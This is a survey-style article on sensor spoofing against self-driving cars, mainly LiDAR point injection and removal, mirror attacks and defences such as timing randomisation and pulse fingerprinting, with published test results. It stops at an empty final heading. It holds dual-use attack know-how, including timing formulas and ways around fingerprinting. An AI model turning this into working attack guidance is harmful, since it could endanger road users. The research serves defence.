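# Sensor Spoofing Attacks That Feed False State to Autonomous Machines

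## How sensors produce the state that safety rules are checked against

Sensor spoofing means causing a sensor, from outside the machine, to report something false that looks like a valid measurement. It affects machines that move without a human at the controls, chiefly self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots. These machines have no direct access to their true state, meaning where they and the things around them actually are, and how they move. Their sensors deliver measurements, which are raw readings, and their software computes a state estimate from them. Every later decision depends on that estimate, and so does any check of whether the decision is safe.

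In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' label for a survey), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against such sensors and on defences. They found that cars, ground robots and drones share one basic architecture, so one description of the path from sensor to motion covers all three.

### What the sensors measure

Five kinds of sensor supply most of the measurements. *SoK*, a 2020 survey by Yan, Shin and colleagues, divides sensors into passive ones, which take in an existing signal, and active ones, which emit a signal and measure what comes back.

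A camera is a passive sensor that records, as a grid of pixels, how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. A single image contains no distances, so software has to infer them, for instance from the apparent size of a familiar object or from a second camera.

LiDAR is an active sensor that emits short laser pulses and times their return. The distance is d = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between emission and return. Combining each distance in a scan with the direction of its pulse gives a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud.

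Radar does something similar with radio waves. The delay of the echo gives an object's distance, the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler shift) gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes, and differences in phase give the object's direction. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) describes how an attacker can forge any of the three, using a false delay to change the apparent distance, a false frequency shift to imitate motion, or a manipulated phase to change the apparent direction.

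A satellite navigation receiver computes its position, velocity and time from timed radio signals sent by several satellites. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS, Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and the European Union's Galileo.

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration with accelerometers and rotation with gyroscopes. Software adds up these readings over time to calculate speed, orientation and, for short periods, position, but small errors also accumulate. Drones depend on the IMU to stay level, and Zhang and colleagues report that the innermost control loop in PX4, an open-source autopilot, runs 400 times per second.

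### From one reading to the brake

When a LiDAR pulse from a car's roof strikes a stopped vehicle 25 m ahead, the light returns after about 167 nanoseconds. Inside the sensor, a transducer turns the light into an electrical signal, amplifiers and filters clean it, and a converter turns it into a number. Yan and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust" because each component typically processes its input as valid. The software downstream works only with the number. For example, Fu and Xu describe in Communications of the ACM a drone whose flight software represents gyroscope output as a signed integer.

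A single distance gives little information, so detection software uses the whole point cloud. It groups neighbouring points into objects and assigns each a position, a size and usually a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Many systems also keep an occupancy grid, a map of small cells marked as free or occupied. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) note in *MirrorGuard* that points the detector can label only as "unknown" may still fill cells of the grid and stop the vehicle. In parallel, localisation software computes the car's own position from satellite navigation or by matching sensor data against a detailed map.

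Tracking software then links detections across successive scans. It estimates a speed and heading for an object that recurs in a consistent place, but an object that appears in only one scan may never become a track. Sensor fusion combines these results with camera and radar results, either before or after tracking, depending on the design. If the sensors disagree, the outcome depends on which one the fusion software weights most heavily.

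This process produces the state estimate, which consists of a list of objects with their positions and speeds, the car's own position and speed, and the lanes, signs and lights that apply to it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, defines a sensing system as a function ŝ: X → S, where X is the set of possible raw sensor and map data and S is the set of possible states. The function's output only approximates the true state s. The paper lists four kinds of error: missing an object, reporting one that does not exist (a "ghost"), misjudging an object's position or speed, and misreading its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light.

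A planner uses the state estimate to propose an action, every 100 milliseconds in the Mobileye implementation. In some designs, a rule checker then compares the proposed action and the state estimate with fixed safety rules, and allows or blocks the action. Controllers translate any action that isn't blocked into commands for the actuators (brakes, steering and motors). For the stopped vehicle at 25 m, this sequence should end with the brakes being applied.

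### What counts as spoofing

Yan and colleagues define the goal of spoofing as "seemingly legitimate but erroneous measurements", and contrast it with denial of service, where the sensor delivers nothing usable. Denial of service is usually called jamming, or blinding when the sensor is a camera. Software can in principle detect the gap left by a jammed sensor and respond cautiously, whereas a spoofed sensor supplies a plausible number. To be plausible, the false signal has to resemble the signal the sensor normally receives. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) distinguishes simple spoofing, in which the attacker injects a signal blindly, from an advanced kind in which the attacker first records the original signal and fits the false one to it.

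One incident can involve both jamming and spoofing. According to Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual for aircraft equipment, a spoofer that only partially captures a receiver produces effects much like those of jamming, while full capture without detection can produce misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* that the effects can continue after the spoofing stops.

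Spoofing a sensor is different from breaking into the machine's software, even when both produce the same false obstacle. An intruder who alters code, forges network messages or replaces a sensor's feed through a port under the bonnet has tampered with the machine. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*, place such attacks in separate layers from attacks on the physical sensing, and point out that the physical kind can bypass authentication and encryption because it acts upstream of them. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital components, but nothing comparable authenticates the measurement itself. A false reading can therefore travel through intact software over a properly encrypted link.

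Printed patterns designed to fool a recognition model also fall outside the definition, though less clearly. Researchers have made stickers and images that cause a classifier to mislabel a sign or overlook a car. The camera correctly records the light reflected by the sticker, and the error arises afterwards, in a model with exploitable weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues list such patches among camera attacks, while *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) treats jamming, spoofing and subtle adversarial perturbations as three separate categories.

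A roadside mirror is a borderline case of spoofing. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) showed that a flat mirror can redirect a LiDAR's own pulses onto another surface and back. The sensor calculates position as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it adds the two legs of the path and places the point behind the mirror. If the light travels 10 m to the mirror and another 5 m to a wall, the LiDAR reports a point 15 m away where nothing stands. The mirror can also deflect pulses away from a real object, which then disappears from the point cloud. Nobody has forged a signal, and Bouferroum and colleagues stress that every such return is a genuine time-of-flight measurement, but the mirror still counts as spoofing because the points the LiDAR reports are false.

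Yan and colleagues would not count it, because their narrower category requires the attacker to generate a physical signal. They also exclude changes to the thing being measured, such as warming a thermocouple with a hair dryer, because the air near the sensor really is hot. By the same reasoning, a picture of a person on a billboard is not sensor spoofing in the strict sense. The light is real, the camera records it accurately, and even the label "person" is a fair description of the picture. The error is the inference that a solid human being is standing there. Higgins and colleagues mention billboards, fast-food signs and the moon causing such errors in cars with no attacker involved. The resulting state estimate can be just as false as one produced by spoofing, and an attacker can show an image for that purpose, so security researchers study projected and displayed images together with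 strict sensor spoofing. An image of this kind, which has no depth but which the machine takes for a real object, is called a phantom.

The third case is a satellite signal that someone receives in one place and rebroadcasts in another. The signal's content is authentic, but a receiver that locks on to the rebroadcast computes the position of the antenna that first picked up the signal, and so reports a false position that looks valid. This is spoofing, and the receiver's output is the same whether the rebroadcast is an attack or an accident. The FAA (2016) uses the phrase "unintentional spoofing" for the effect of badly installed or modified GPS repeaters on aircraft receivers.

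### A rule with numbers

Consider a rule that says a car may keep its speed only if it can stop before the nearest obstacle. It is a simplified form of a rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. For a car following another in the same lane, RSS gives the minimum safe distance as

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

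or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time of the rear car, a the most it might accelerate during that time, b the braking it can be relied on to apply, and B the hardest braking expected of the front car. When the distance falls below d_min, the rear car owes a "proper response", which is to brake at b or harder once the response time has passed. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which tests a formal version of RSS, the rule takes the form of an envelope: at a safe distance the car may accelerate or brake as it likes within its limits, and otherwise it must carry out the set response.

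If the obstacle is stationary (v_f = 0) and the car holds its speed while reacting (a = 0), the formula reduces to d = vρ + v²/(2b). At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 7 m/s², the car covers 8.3 m before the brakes act and 19.8 m while braking, so it needs about 28 m to stop.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, classes the response time and braking rates as static parameters, fixed in advance for the scenario, and the quantities that describe the current driving situation as dynamic. In the simplified rule, the dynamic inputs are the distance to the obstacle and the car's own speed, and the checker takes both from the state estimate.

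| True state of the road | Nearest obstacle in the estimate | Checker's output at 60 km/h | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at 25 m | 25 m | Brake | Correct |
| Obstacle at 25 m | None | Keep speed | Wrongful permission |
| Empty | 15 m | Brake | Wrongful veto |
| Empty | None | Keep speed | Correct |

A wrongful permission occurs when the checker allows an action that the rule would forbid if applied to the true state. A wrongful veto occurs when the checker blocks an action that the rule would allow if applied to the true state. In the second and third rows, the checker's arithmetic is correct.

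If an obstacle first comes into view 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, it is 3 m too close for a full stop. A car that brakes at once will hit it at about 24 km/h, while a car that the checker wrongly allows to keep its speed will hit it at 60 km/h. An attacker can cause this error without making the obstacle vanish from the estimate. Shifting the obstacle's estimated position from 25 m to 29 m is enough, as is making the car's estimate of its own speed too low. At an estimated 50 km/h, the required stopping distance drops to about 21 m, so the checker lets the car continue.

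An error in the estimated state does not always change the result of the safety check. A false obstacle 60 m ahead does not affect the result for a car that needs 28 m to stop, at least until the car gets closer, and a missed object behind a crash barrier may never affect it.

A wrongful veto only slows the car down, but this may still cause harm on a road with other traffic. Bouferroum and colleagues ran the mirror attack in a driving simulator on a car controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware. In every undefended attack run, the car stopped for an obstacle that did not exist, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind. RSS would probably hold the following driver responsible for keeping too short a distance.

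## False obstacles in LiDAR data

An attacker can try to make a car brake on an empty road by adding false points to its LiDAR point cloud. Since 2015, researchers have added such points with laser pulses, electromagnetic interference and ordinary mirrors. Most laser experiments before 2023 used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 of 2016. Many later LiDARs have features that block some of the effects those experiments achieved, so the older results hold only for sensors that work the same way.

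### Why a stray pulse counts as an echo

LiDAR calculates distance only from the echo's delay, using d = cΔt/2. An echo that arrives 200 ns after the pulse left registers as an object 30 m away, and another 10 ns of delay moves the point 1.5 m outwards.

After each pulse, the sensor accepts light for a fixed time and attributes whatever arrives to that pulse. It needs a cut-off because it fires at regular intervals, so a late echo might belong to an earlier pulse. According to *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017), the receiving time usually lasts only as long as light needs to travel to the limit of the sensor's range and back, and a dead time follows in which the sensor ignores all light. For the VLP-16, which has a range of 100 m, the receiving time is 667 ns.

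A basic LiDAR accepts any light that arrives in its receive window as a legitimate echo. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) starts from this weakness and presents a chip designed to resist spoofing. The spoofer's light is also much stronger than a real echo. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured wall reflections below 70 on an intensity scale from 0 to 255, and spoofed points above 200. They chose a strong laser to make the false points easy to count, but any spoofer that shines straight into the receiver has an advantage over an echo that has scattered off a surface.

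The sensor determines a point's direction from its own orientation when it emits the pulse. A spoofer therefore controls the distance of a false point but not, in general, its direction, and it can affect only the directions in which the receiver accepts its light. The receiver's acceptance angle could be tiny, since a spinning LiDAR hardly turns while it waits for an echo. Shin and colleagues calculated that the VLP-16 needs an angle of only 0.0048°, but their spoofing experiment implied an angle of about 2°. At 55 m, 2° covers a width of 1.9 m, nearly the width of a car.

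A curved sensor cover can make false points appear in directions other than that of the light source. Shin and colleagues observed this when they shone a strong, steady light at the VLP-16 from an oblique angle, and they attributed it to refraction or reflection in the curved glass. They expected timed pulses to have the same effect, but their pulsed laser was too weak to test this.

### Relayed and synchronised pulses

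The simplest way to place a false point is to receive the LiDAR's pulse, wait, and send a copy back. If the spoofer is at distance s from the sensor and the false point should appear at distance d, the necessary wait is

t = 2(d − s)/c.

A spoofer cannot relay a pulse before receiving it, so a relayed pulse cannot place a point nearer than the spoofer. A spoofer 30 m ahead can create a false obstacle at 40 m by waiting 67 ns, but not one at 15 m. The car in the earlier example needs about 28 m to stop from 60 km/h, so a false obstacle at 40 m would not yet make its rule checker intervene.

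Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015), in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, demonstrated a relay attack on an ibeo LUX 3, a LiDAR that scans four flat layers at ranges of up to 200 m. In their laboratory, the sensor faced a wall 1 m away. When they relayed its pulses from a second position, it also reported objects at 20 m and 50 m. By controlling the delay, they then made a copy of the wall appear at about 50 m and, in another run, copies at 40, 50 and 70 m. The LUX 3 can record up to three echoes for each pulse, so the false walls appeared alongside the real one.

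Petit and colleagues give no success rate for these trials. Sato and colleagues say the attack produced at least 200 points. The sensor's tracking software usually classed the false walls as "unknown big" and sometimes as a car. It gave one wall three different identity numbers in less than half a second, so it never tracked that wall as one continuous object. A planner that waits for a stable track might not have reacted.

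Shin and colleagues pointed out another practical weakness of relaying. If the attacker drives ahead of the victim, the attacker's own vehicle is closer than any obstacle it can create, so braking for that vehicle is more urgent than braking for the false obstacle.

A spoofer can place false points between itself and the sensor if it synchronises its pulses with the LiDAR's. Many older LiDARs fire at constant intervals and in a fixed order of directions, so a spoofer that has detected one pulse can work out when later ones will leave. For example, a spoofer 12 m from the LiDAR can create a point at 8 m only by sending its pulse about 27 ns before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, so it has to predict that pulse. Shin and colleagues created such points on a VLP-16 from 12 m away, but never more than ten at once.

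### How many points make a car

According to Sato and colleagues, a real vehicle close ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15° of the sensor's view. The spoofers of 2019 and 2020 produced at most about 200 points across roughly 8°. Such a sparse pattern looks little like a nearby car, so these attacks relied on a weakness in the detection software. Cars that are far away or partly hidden also return few points, and a detector trained to recognise them may mistake a sparse false pattern for a car.

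In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) repeated Shin and colleagues' attack on the VLP-16 with faster pulses and a better focused beam. They could place points at all 16 of the sensor's vertical angles and across 8° horizontally, at more than 10 m. According to Sato and colleagues, the attack used 60 points against the detector. The pattern of points was computed to exploit a particular neural network, so the attacker needed to know that network's internals.

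Sun, Cao and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2020. According to Sato and colleagues, the 2020 attack used about 200 points arranged like the surface of a vehicle and was again tested only on the VLP-16. In 2023, Jin, Ji and colleagues reached about 4,200 points with PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack they tested on two LiDAR models. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, also puts PLA-LiDAR's capability in the thousands of points.

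Using better optics and steadier timing, Sato and colleagues injected between 6,131 and 7,950 points into a VLP-16 from distances of 2 to 10 m. The injected points spanned more than 80° of the sensor's view and replaced between 87% and 99% of the points in that sector. This is enough to draw a complete nearby car, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit the weakness in the detector. It also undermines software defences that assume a spoofer can produce only sparse or crude shapes.

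The spoofer forms a shape by choosing a distance for each direction in which the LiDAR fires, and it can move each point only along its beam. Sato and colleagues reproduced the outlines of a car, a person and text. Individual points strayed from their intended distance by about 10 cm within a scan, and the whole shape moved back and forth by about 35 cm between scans.

To test how detectors respond to such shapes, the same researchers added a simulated false car to a scene from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They placed it at 15 distances between 0 and 14 m and counted the attack as successful if the detector reported any object overlapping the false car. When the attacker could control the timing of each pulse, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases against five detector designs trained on KITTI. Reducing the false car to 100 randomly chosen points lowered the success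 rate by 3% on average.

The number of LiDAR points a detector needs to report a vehicle depends heavily on its training data. Versions of PointPillars trained on the Lyft and nuScenes datasets reported a vehicle from as few as 10 points. This sensitivity also helps them detect real cars that are mostly hidden, so requiring more points would increase the risk of missing one.

These rates describe single scans processed by detection software. They don't show that a car would brake, since tracking and planning come after detection. Sato and colleagues also did not solve the problem of aiming at a moving vehicle in this study, though road tests at 60 km/h followed.

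### What newer sensors block

Sato and colleagues examined nine LiDAR models released between 2016 and 2021 and measured point injection on seven of them. They synchronised their pulses with the scan of the two older Velodyne sensors. They could not do this with the other five, so they fired pulses rapidly at random and counted the false points that appeared.

| Sensor | Feature that affects the attack | False points | Could the attacker choose the shape? |
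|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 (2019) | Timing randomisation, uncommon wavelength | 28 | No |
| Intel Realsense L515 (2019) | Timing randomisation | 321 | No |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | No |
| Robosense Helios 5515 (2021) | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | No |
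| Hesai XT32 (2020) | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, the sensor used in most of the earlier literature. On the VLP-32c, each false pulse affected two directions at once and gave both points the same distance. The Horizon reported more than 19,000 false points, but their distances were so random that the outline of the laboratory disappeared, so a large count does not indicate control. The low count for the OS1-32 is due more to its wavelength than to its timing, because the researchers could not obtain a strong enough laser at that wavelength.

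A LiDAR with timing randomisation varies the interval between its pulses unpredictably. The spoofer can no longer calculate when the next pulse will leave, so its own pulses produce points at the wrong distances. Sato and colleagues reported distance errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 m for the Helios and 26 m for the Horizon. When they added errors of this kind to the false car, the attack's average success rate across the five detectors trained on KITTI fell to between 16% and 34%.

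That protection also varies with the training data. For the PointPillars version in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, timing randomisation cut the average attack success rate from 88% to 10%, and for a version trained on Waymo data, from 100% to 16%. With Lyft data the rate fell only to 90%, and with nuScenes data it stayed at 100%. An attack on a randomised sensor can still cause a false detection if the software accepts scattered points as a vehicle. These high rates are probably due partly to the generous definition of success, which required only some overlap with the intended position.

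Randomising a LiDAR's pulse timing stops an attacker from predicting its pulses but not from relaying them, because the attacker relays a pulse only after detecting a real one. Sato and colleagues relayed pulses to a Leddar Pixell, a flash LiDAR that also randomises its timing and illuminates a wide area at once instead of scanning it. The attack moved an entire row of the sensor's measurements much further away.

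Pulse fingerprinting gives the outgoing light a recognisable pattern, and the sensor rejects echoes that lack it. The XT32 sends pulses in pairs, and Sato and colleagues inferred that the gap between them is the fingerprint. Random pulses sometimes matched the gap by chance, which explains the 113 false points. The researchers simulated this result as a false car reduced to about 100 points, and most detectors still reported the car. The simulation may overstate the danger, because the 113 measured points covered a sector much wider than a nearby car, so fewer of them would fall within the car's outline.

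A longer fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would reduce the sensor's range. Eye-safety limits cap a LiDAR's laser power, so a sensor that uses N pulses for each measurement can give each pulse only 1/N of that power. The light that a surface scatters back weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so the useful range falls to about 1/√N of its single-pulse value. A sensor that reaches 200 m with one pulse would reach about 100 m with four. Sato and colleagues suggest codes that need fewer pulses, or wavelengths around 1,550 nm, which are less harmful to the eye. For future LiDARs they recommend timing randomisation, which doesn't reduce range or eye safety.

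*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that manufacturers introduced both features to keep LiDARs from interfering with one another, rather than to stop attacks. A pattern that distinguishes one sensor's signal from another's can be much simpler than one that withstands an attacker. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* reports that adaptive attacks still work against timing fingerprints, and its chip chooses new random parameters for each shot. The design assumes that an attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters.

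Electromagnetic interference can add false points without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports adding about 16,000 this way. As with the Horizon, the count alone does not mean an attacker could arrange the points into a convincing car.

The early synchronised attacks still apply to sensors with constant, predictable timing, and some research still depends on such sensors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), an attack on LiDAR-based localisation, requires a known scan pattern and may have limited effect on LiDARs with randomised timing or pulse signatures. Sato and colleagues did not test any 1,550 nm LiDAR or the proprietary sensors on Waymo's robotaxis, so their comparison doesn't show how those would respond.

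### Mirrors

Timing randomisation and fingerprinting offer no obvious protection against a mirror, because the mirror returns the sensor's own pulse with the correct timing and pattern. Yahia and colleagues tested mirrors in a closed car park and on an adjacent campus road, using a Kia Soul with a roof-mounted Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR and Autoware driving software. Their flat glass mirrors cost about 60 US dollars in total.

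In the first use, the mirror adds an object. The researchers placed an array of mirror tiles at the edge of an intersection, where it reflected the LiDAR's pulses onto a roadside structure. False points appeared behind the mirror in every trial. With two tiles, Autoware reported an object of unknown type at low confidence. With four, it reported a car at about 65% confidence, and with six, a car at 74%. The blocked area in the occupancy grid also grew with the array until it matched the footprint of a vehicle.

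A false object made with a mirror has an advantage over one made with lasers because the mirror image of a stationary surface stays still while the car moves, so it appears in the same position in successive scans. However, the LiDAR can detect it only from certain positions. As the car approached, the number of false points rose and then fell, and the mirror's angle determined when they appeared.

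The researchers then let Autoware drive the car towards the six-tile array at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board. The car stopped for the false object in every attack they count as successful, but they give no success rate. At the shallowest of three mirror angles, the object appeared only when the car was within a few metres and had almost completed the bend, and the car braked abruptly. At the steepest angle, the object appeared early and the car stopped before the turn.

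With the reaction time and braking rate of the earlier example, a car travelling at 8 km/h can stop in about 1.5 m, so these tests show little about the danger at road speeds. To study that danger, Yahia and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, and generated false points from a model fitted to their measurements. The simulated car braked from more than 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. This happened with three different mirror arrangements, which produced about 200, 55 and 25 false points. The simulated car ran CARLA's standard driving agent instead of Autoware, so the result for 25 points may not apply to the software in the Kia.

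In the second use, the mirror hides an object. Yahia and colleagues placed a 50 cm tall traffic cone 4 m from the stationary car and put a mirror in front of the cone. They tried four mirror angles, with two ten-second runs at each. The LiDAR consistently reported a compact cluster of points at the cone when there was no mirror, but with the mirror in place the cone was missing from the point cloud at every angle.

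In the tests with Autoware, the mirror directed pulses onto the ground, and the software interpreted their echoes as continuous road surface. The occupancy grid then marked the cone's position as free and did not show the mirror, a solid object in front of the cone. Software that looks for missing data would have found little to flag, and a rule checker that relied on the grid could have issued a wrongful permission.

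Yahia and colleagues did not let the car drive itself towards the hidden cone, so they demonstrated the false state but not a collision. They ran all their outdoor tests in clear, dry weather and with one family of spinning LiDARs. As a defence, they propose software within the LiDAR that would recognise mirrors by the strength and shape of the returning pulse, since a mirror scatters much less light than most surfaces. They have not built it, and training it would require a large collection of LiDAR data labelled with each surface's material.

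## Real obstacles removed from LiDAR data

Laser pulses, like mirrors, can hide a real obstacle from a LiDAR. Researchers have demonstrated two methods that use laser pulses. One makes the obstacle's points appear at a false distance, where the car's software discards them. The other floods the receiver with strong pulses so that the sensor no longer reports the real echo. Either method can cause a rule checker to allow an action it should forbid.

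### Points that the software discards

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, exploited two ordinary features of LiDAR processing. When several echoes return from one direction, most spinning LiDARs keep only the strongest by default, on the assumption that it comes from a nearby object. The sensor and the software that processes its data also discard points that are usually within about a metre of the sensor, because readings at that range can be inaccurate and many come from rain or the car's own roof.

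If a pedestrian stands 12 m from the car, the real echo returns after 80 ns. A synchronised spoofer can make a stronger pulse arrive almost as soon as the LiDAR has fired, so the sensor records a point a few tens of centimetres away instead of the pedestrian's echo. The software then deletes that point for being too close, leaving no points in the pedestrian's direction.

This filtering can happen in the sensor's firmware, the driver software that passes on its data, or the driving software itself. A designer could switch off the filtering in the last two, but users usually can't change the firmware. Cao and colleagues also tried setting the LiDAR to record two echoes per pulse, but in their test with a traffic cone, both the cone and the false points still disappeared.

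The attack does not rely on a weakness in a particular detector, but some detectors tolerate more missing data than others. Cao and colleagues simulated it on 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI, at distances of 6 to 28 m. Apollo's detector lost pedestrians when 3° of the view was blanked out, and vehicles at 15°. Autoware, which groups neighbouring points instead of using a trained model, kept some trace of pedestrians until the gap reached 8°, and of vehicles until 23°. The physical attack on a VLP-16 blanked out up to 45° indoors. Outdoors, it covered a smaller angle as distance increased, and less by day than at night.

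Adding a camera did not make up for the missing points. With all of the vehicles' LiDAR points removed, three detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data found 6%, 8% and 0% of the vehicles, down from 72%, 82% and 44%.

To test the attack on a moving vehicle, the researchers drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m ahead, with the spoofer to one side. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. A person was driving, so the test did not show what driving software would have done.

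They studied that question in a simulator, with Apollo driving at up to 32 km/h towards a pedestrian or a stationary car. Hiding a sector 5° wide led to collisions, even when the obstacle was invisible for only 40% of the journey. The car sped up when it should have slowed down, and was too close to avoid the obstacle by the time it reappeared. With the braking rate and reaction time of the earlier example, a car at 32 km/h needs about 10 m to stop. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in the sector, which the real attack did not always do.

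This kind of removal leaves an obvious trace because the affected sector contains no points, not even from the road. Cao and colleagues proposed a check that flags any horizontal gap wider than 1°. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, and it passed 99.98% of about 7,480 normal KITTI scenes. At ten scans per second, that error rate would mean a false alarm about every eight minutes. Another check, which looks for shadows in the point cloud without a matching object, flagged 17.5% of normal scenes, too many for continuous use. Timing randomisation prevents this synchronised attack.

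### Echoes lost among stronger pulses

High-frequency removal does not require the spoofer to synchronise with the LiDAR. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues introduced it in their comparison of nine LiDAR models. The spoofer fires pulses much more often than the LiDAR, so at least one falls into nearly every receive window. Because that pulse is stronger than the real echo, the sensor calculates a distance from it instead. The pulse's delay varies between directions, so the points that should outline a pedestrian appear at random distances along their beams. The sensor still reports points, but they no longer form a shape that a detector recognises.

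*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) classifies this attack as jamming, although each false point looks like a valid reading.

Randomised timing doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker doesn't need to predict the timing. Pulse fingerprinting helps, because the attacker's high-frequency pulses match the gap between the sensor's paired pulses only by chance. In the earlier study, the attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against a sensor with fingerprinting.

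In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, looked for a way around fingerprinting. If the sensor tolerates an error of T_α in the gap, and the spoofer's pulses are T_A apart, they estimate the chance of a match as

p = min(1, T_α / T_A).

Pulses fired closer together match more often, and below a certain spacing they always match. However, firing that quickly makes the laser overheat and lose power, and once its pulses are weaker than the real echoes, the sensor reports the real echoes again. The adaptive version of the attack fires rapidly only while the LiDAR is scanning the target's direction, so the laser can cool for the rest of each rotation. The attacker has to know roughly when the LiDAR faces the target, but not the exact timing of each pulse.

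In the laboratory, the adaptive attack removed all the points in a 20° sector from a Hesai AT128 and 96% from a Hesai XT32, while the ordinary attack removed at most about 20% from either. In a 60° sector, the adaptive attack still removed 90% of the points from the AT128, but only 38% from the XT32. The ordinary attack did work on a third fingerprinting sensor, the Livox Mid-360, probably because that sensor accepts a larger error in the gap. A buyer therefore can't tell how well a sensor will resist these attacks just from knowing that it uses fingerprinting.

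### Road tests at up to 60 km/h

According to Sato and colleagues, nobody had previously tested LiDAR spoofing on a car approaching at more than about 5 km/h. They tested it at higher speeds on a closed, straight, flat road. The spoofer and a pedestrian both stood 2 m from the driving lane, with the pedestrian 10 m in front of the spoofer. A human drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof toward them four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

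The attack began when the car was about 110 m from the spoofer and 100 m from the pedestrian. The spoofer located the LiDAR by its infrared light and turned to follow it. The aim had to be precise, because an error of 1° misses by about 1.7 m at 100 m. The researchers measured success only over the last 70 m before the pedestrian, once the car had reached its intended speed, so the success rates don't apply at 110 m.

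An attack succeeded when detection software missed the pedestrian. The table shows the results at 60 km/h and how often the software missed the pedestrian without an attack. The study reports one set of no-attack figures for all speeds.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, high-frequency removal | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, adaptive removal | Hesai AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
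| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The attack worked well against the Horizon, which randomises its timing but has no fingerprinting. Between 20 and 40 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never found them with it. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

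Sato and colleagues emphasise the 20 m mark because it is the braking distance from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian were in the lane and became visible only at 20 m, the car in the earlier example would brake too late and hit them at nearly 40 km/h. A 96% success rate leaves some chance of an earlier detection. At 60 km/h, a car travels from 30 to 20 m away in 0.6 s, or about six scans at ten scans per second. If the misses are independent, the detector has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding the pedestrian at least once in those scans, though one detection may not be enough to create a track.

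The attack's headline figure of 100% against the AT128, the sensor with fingerprinting, is for distances beyond 40 m. Between 20 and 30 m, where a car at this speed has to start braking, the detector missed the obstacle no more often under attack than without it. Sato and colleagues explain that the adaptive attack fires only after the spoofer detects a pulse from the LiDAR, and its receiver missed some pulses. The detector was also so unreliable without an attack that it is hard to tell from the data how much protection fingerprinting provides at close range.

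The researchers also tried to inject a false wall at 60 km/h, this time using a Velodyne VLP-32c, which fires in a fixed pattern. The wall contained an average of 1,016 points when the car was 20 to 30 m away, but only 248 at 50 to 60 m. They argue that a car would have to brake hard for such a wall. They report only the number of points for the high-speed runs, not whether a detector recognised an obstacle.

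All of these results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker has to know the height of the LiDAR, and the road has to be straight and flat, because the spoofer turns only from side to side. Sato and colleagues point out that cars mostly reach high speeds on such roads. The spoofer also follows only one LiDAR at a time. Ordinary high-frequency removal requires no knowledge of the scan, the adaptive version requires its approximate timing, and injection requires the exact firing pattern. The researchers acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences. They informed companies that use LiDAR before publishing.

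### A collision at 5 km/h

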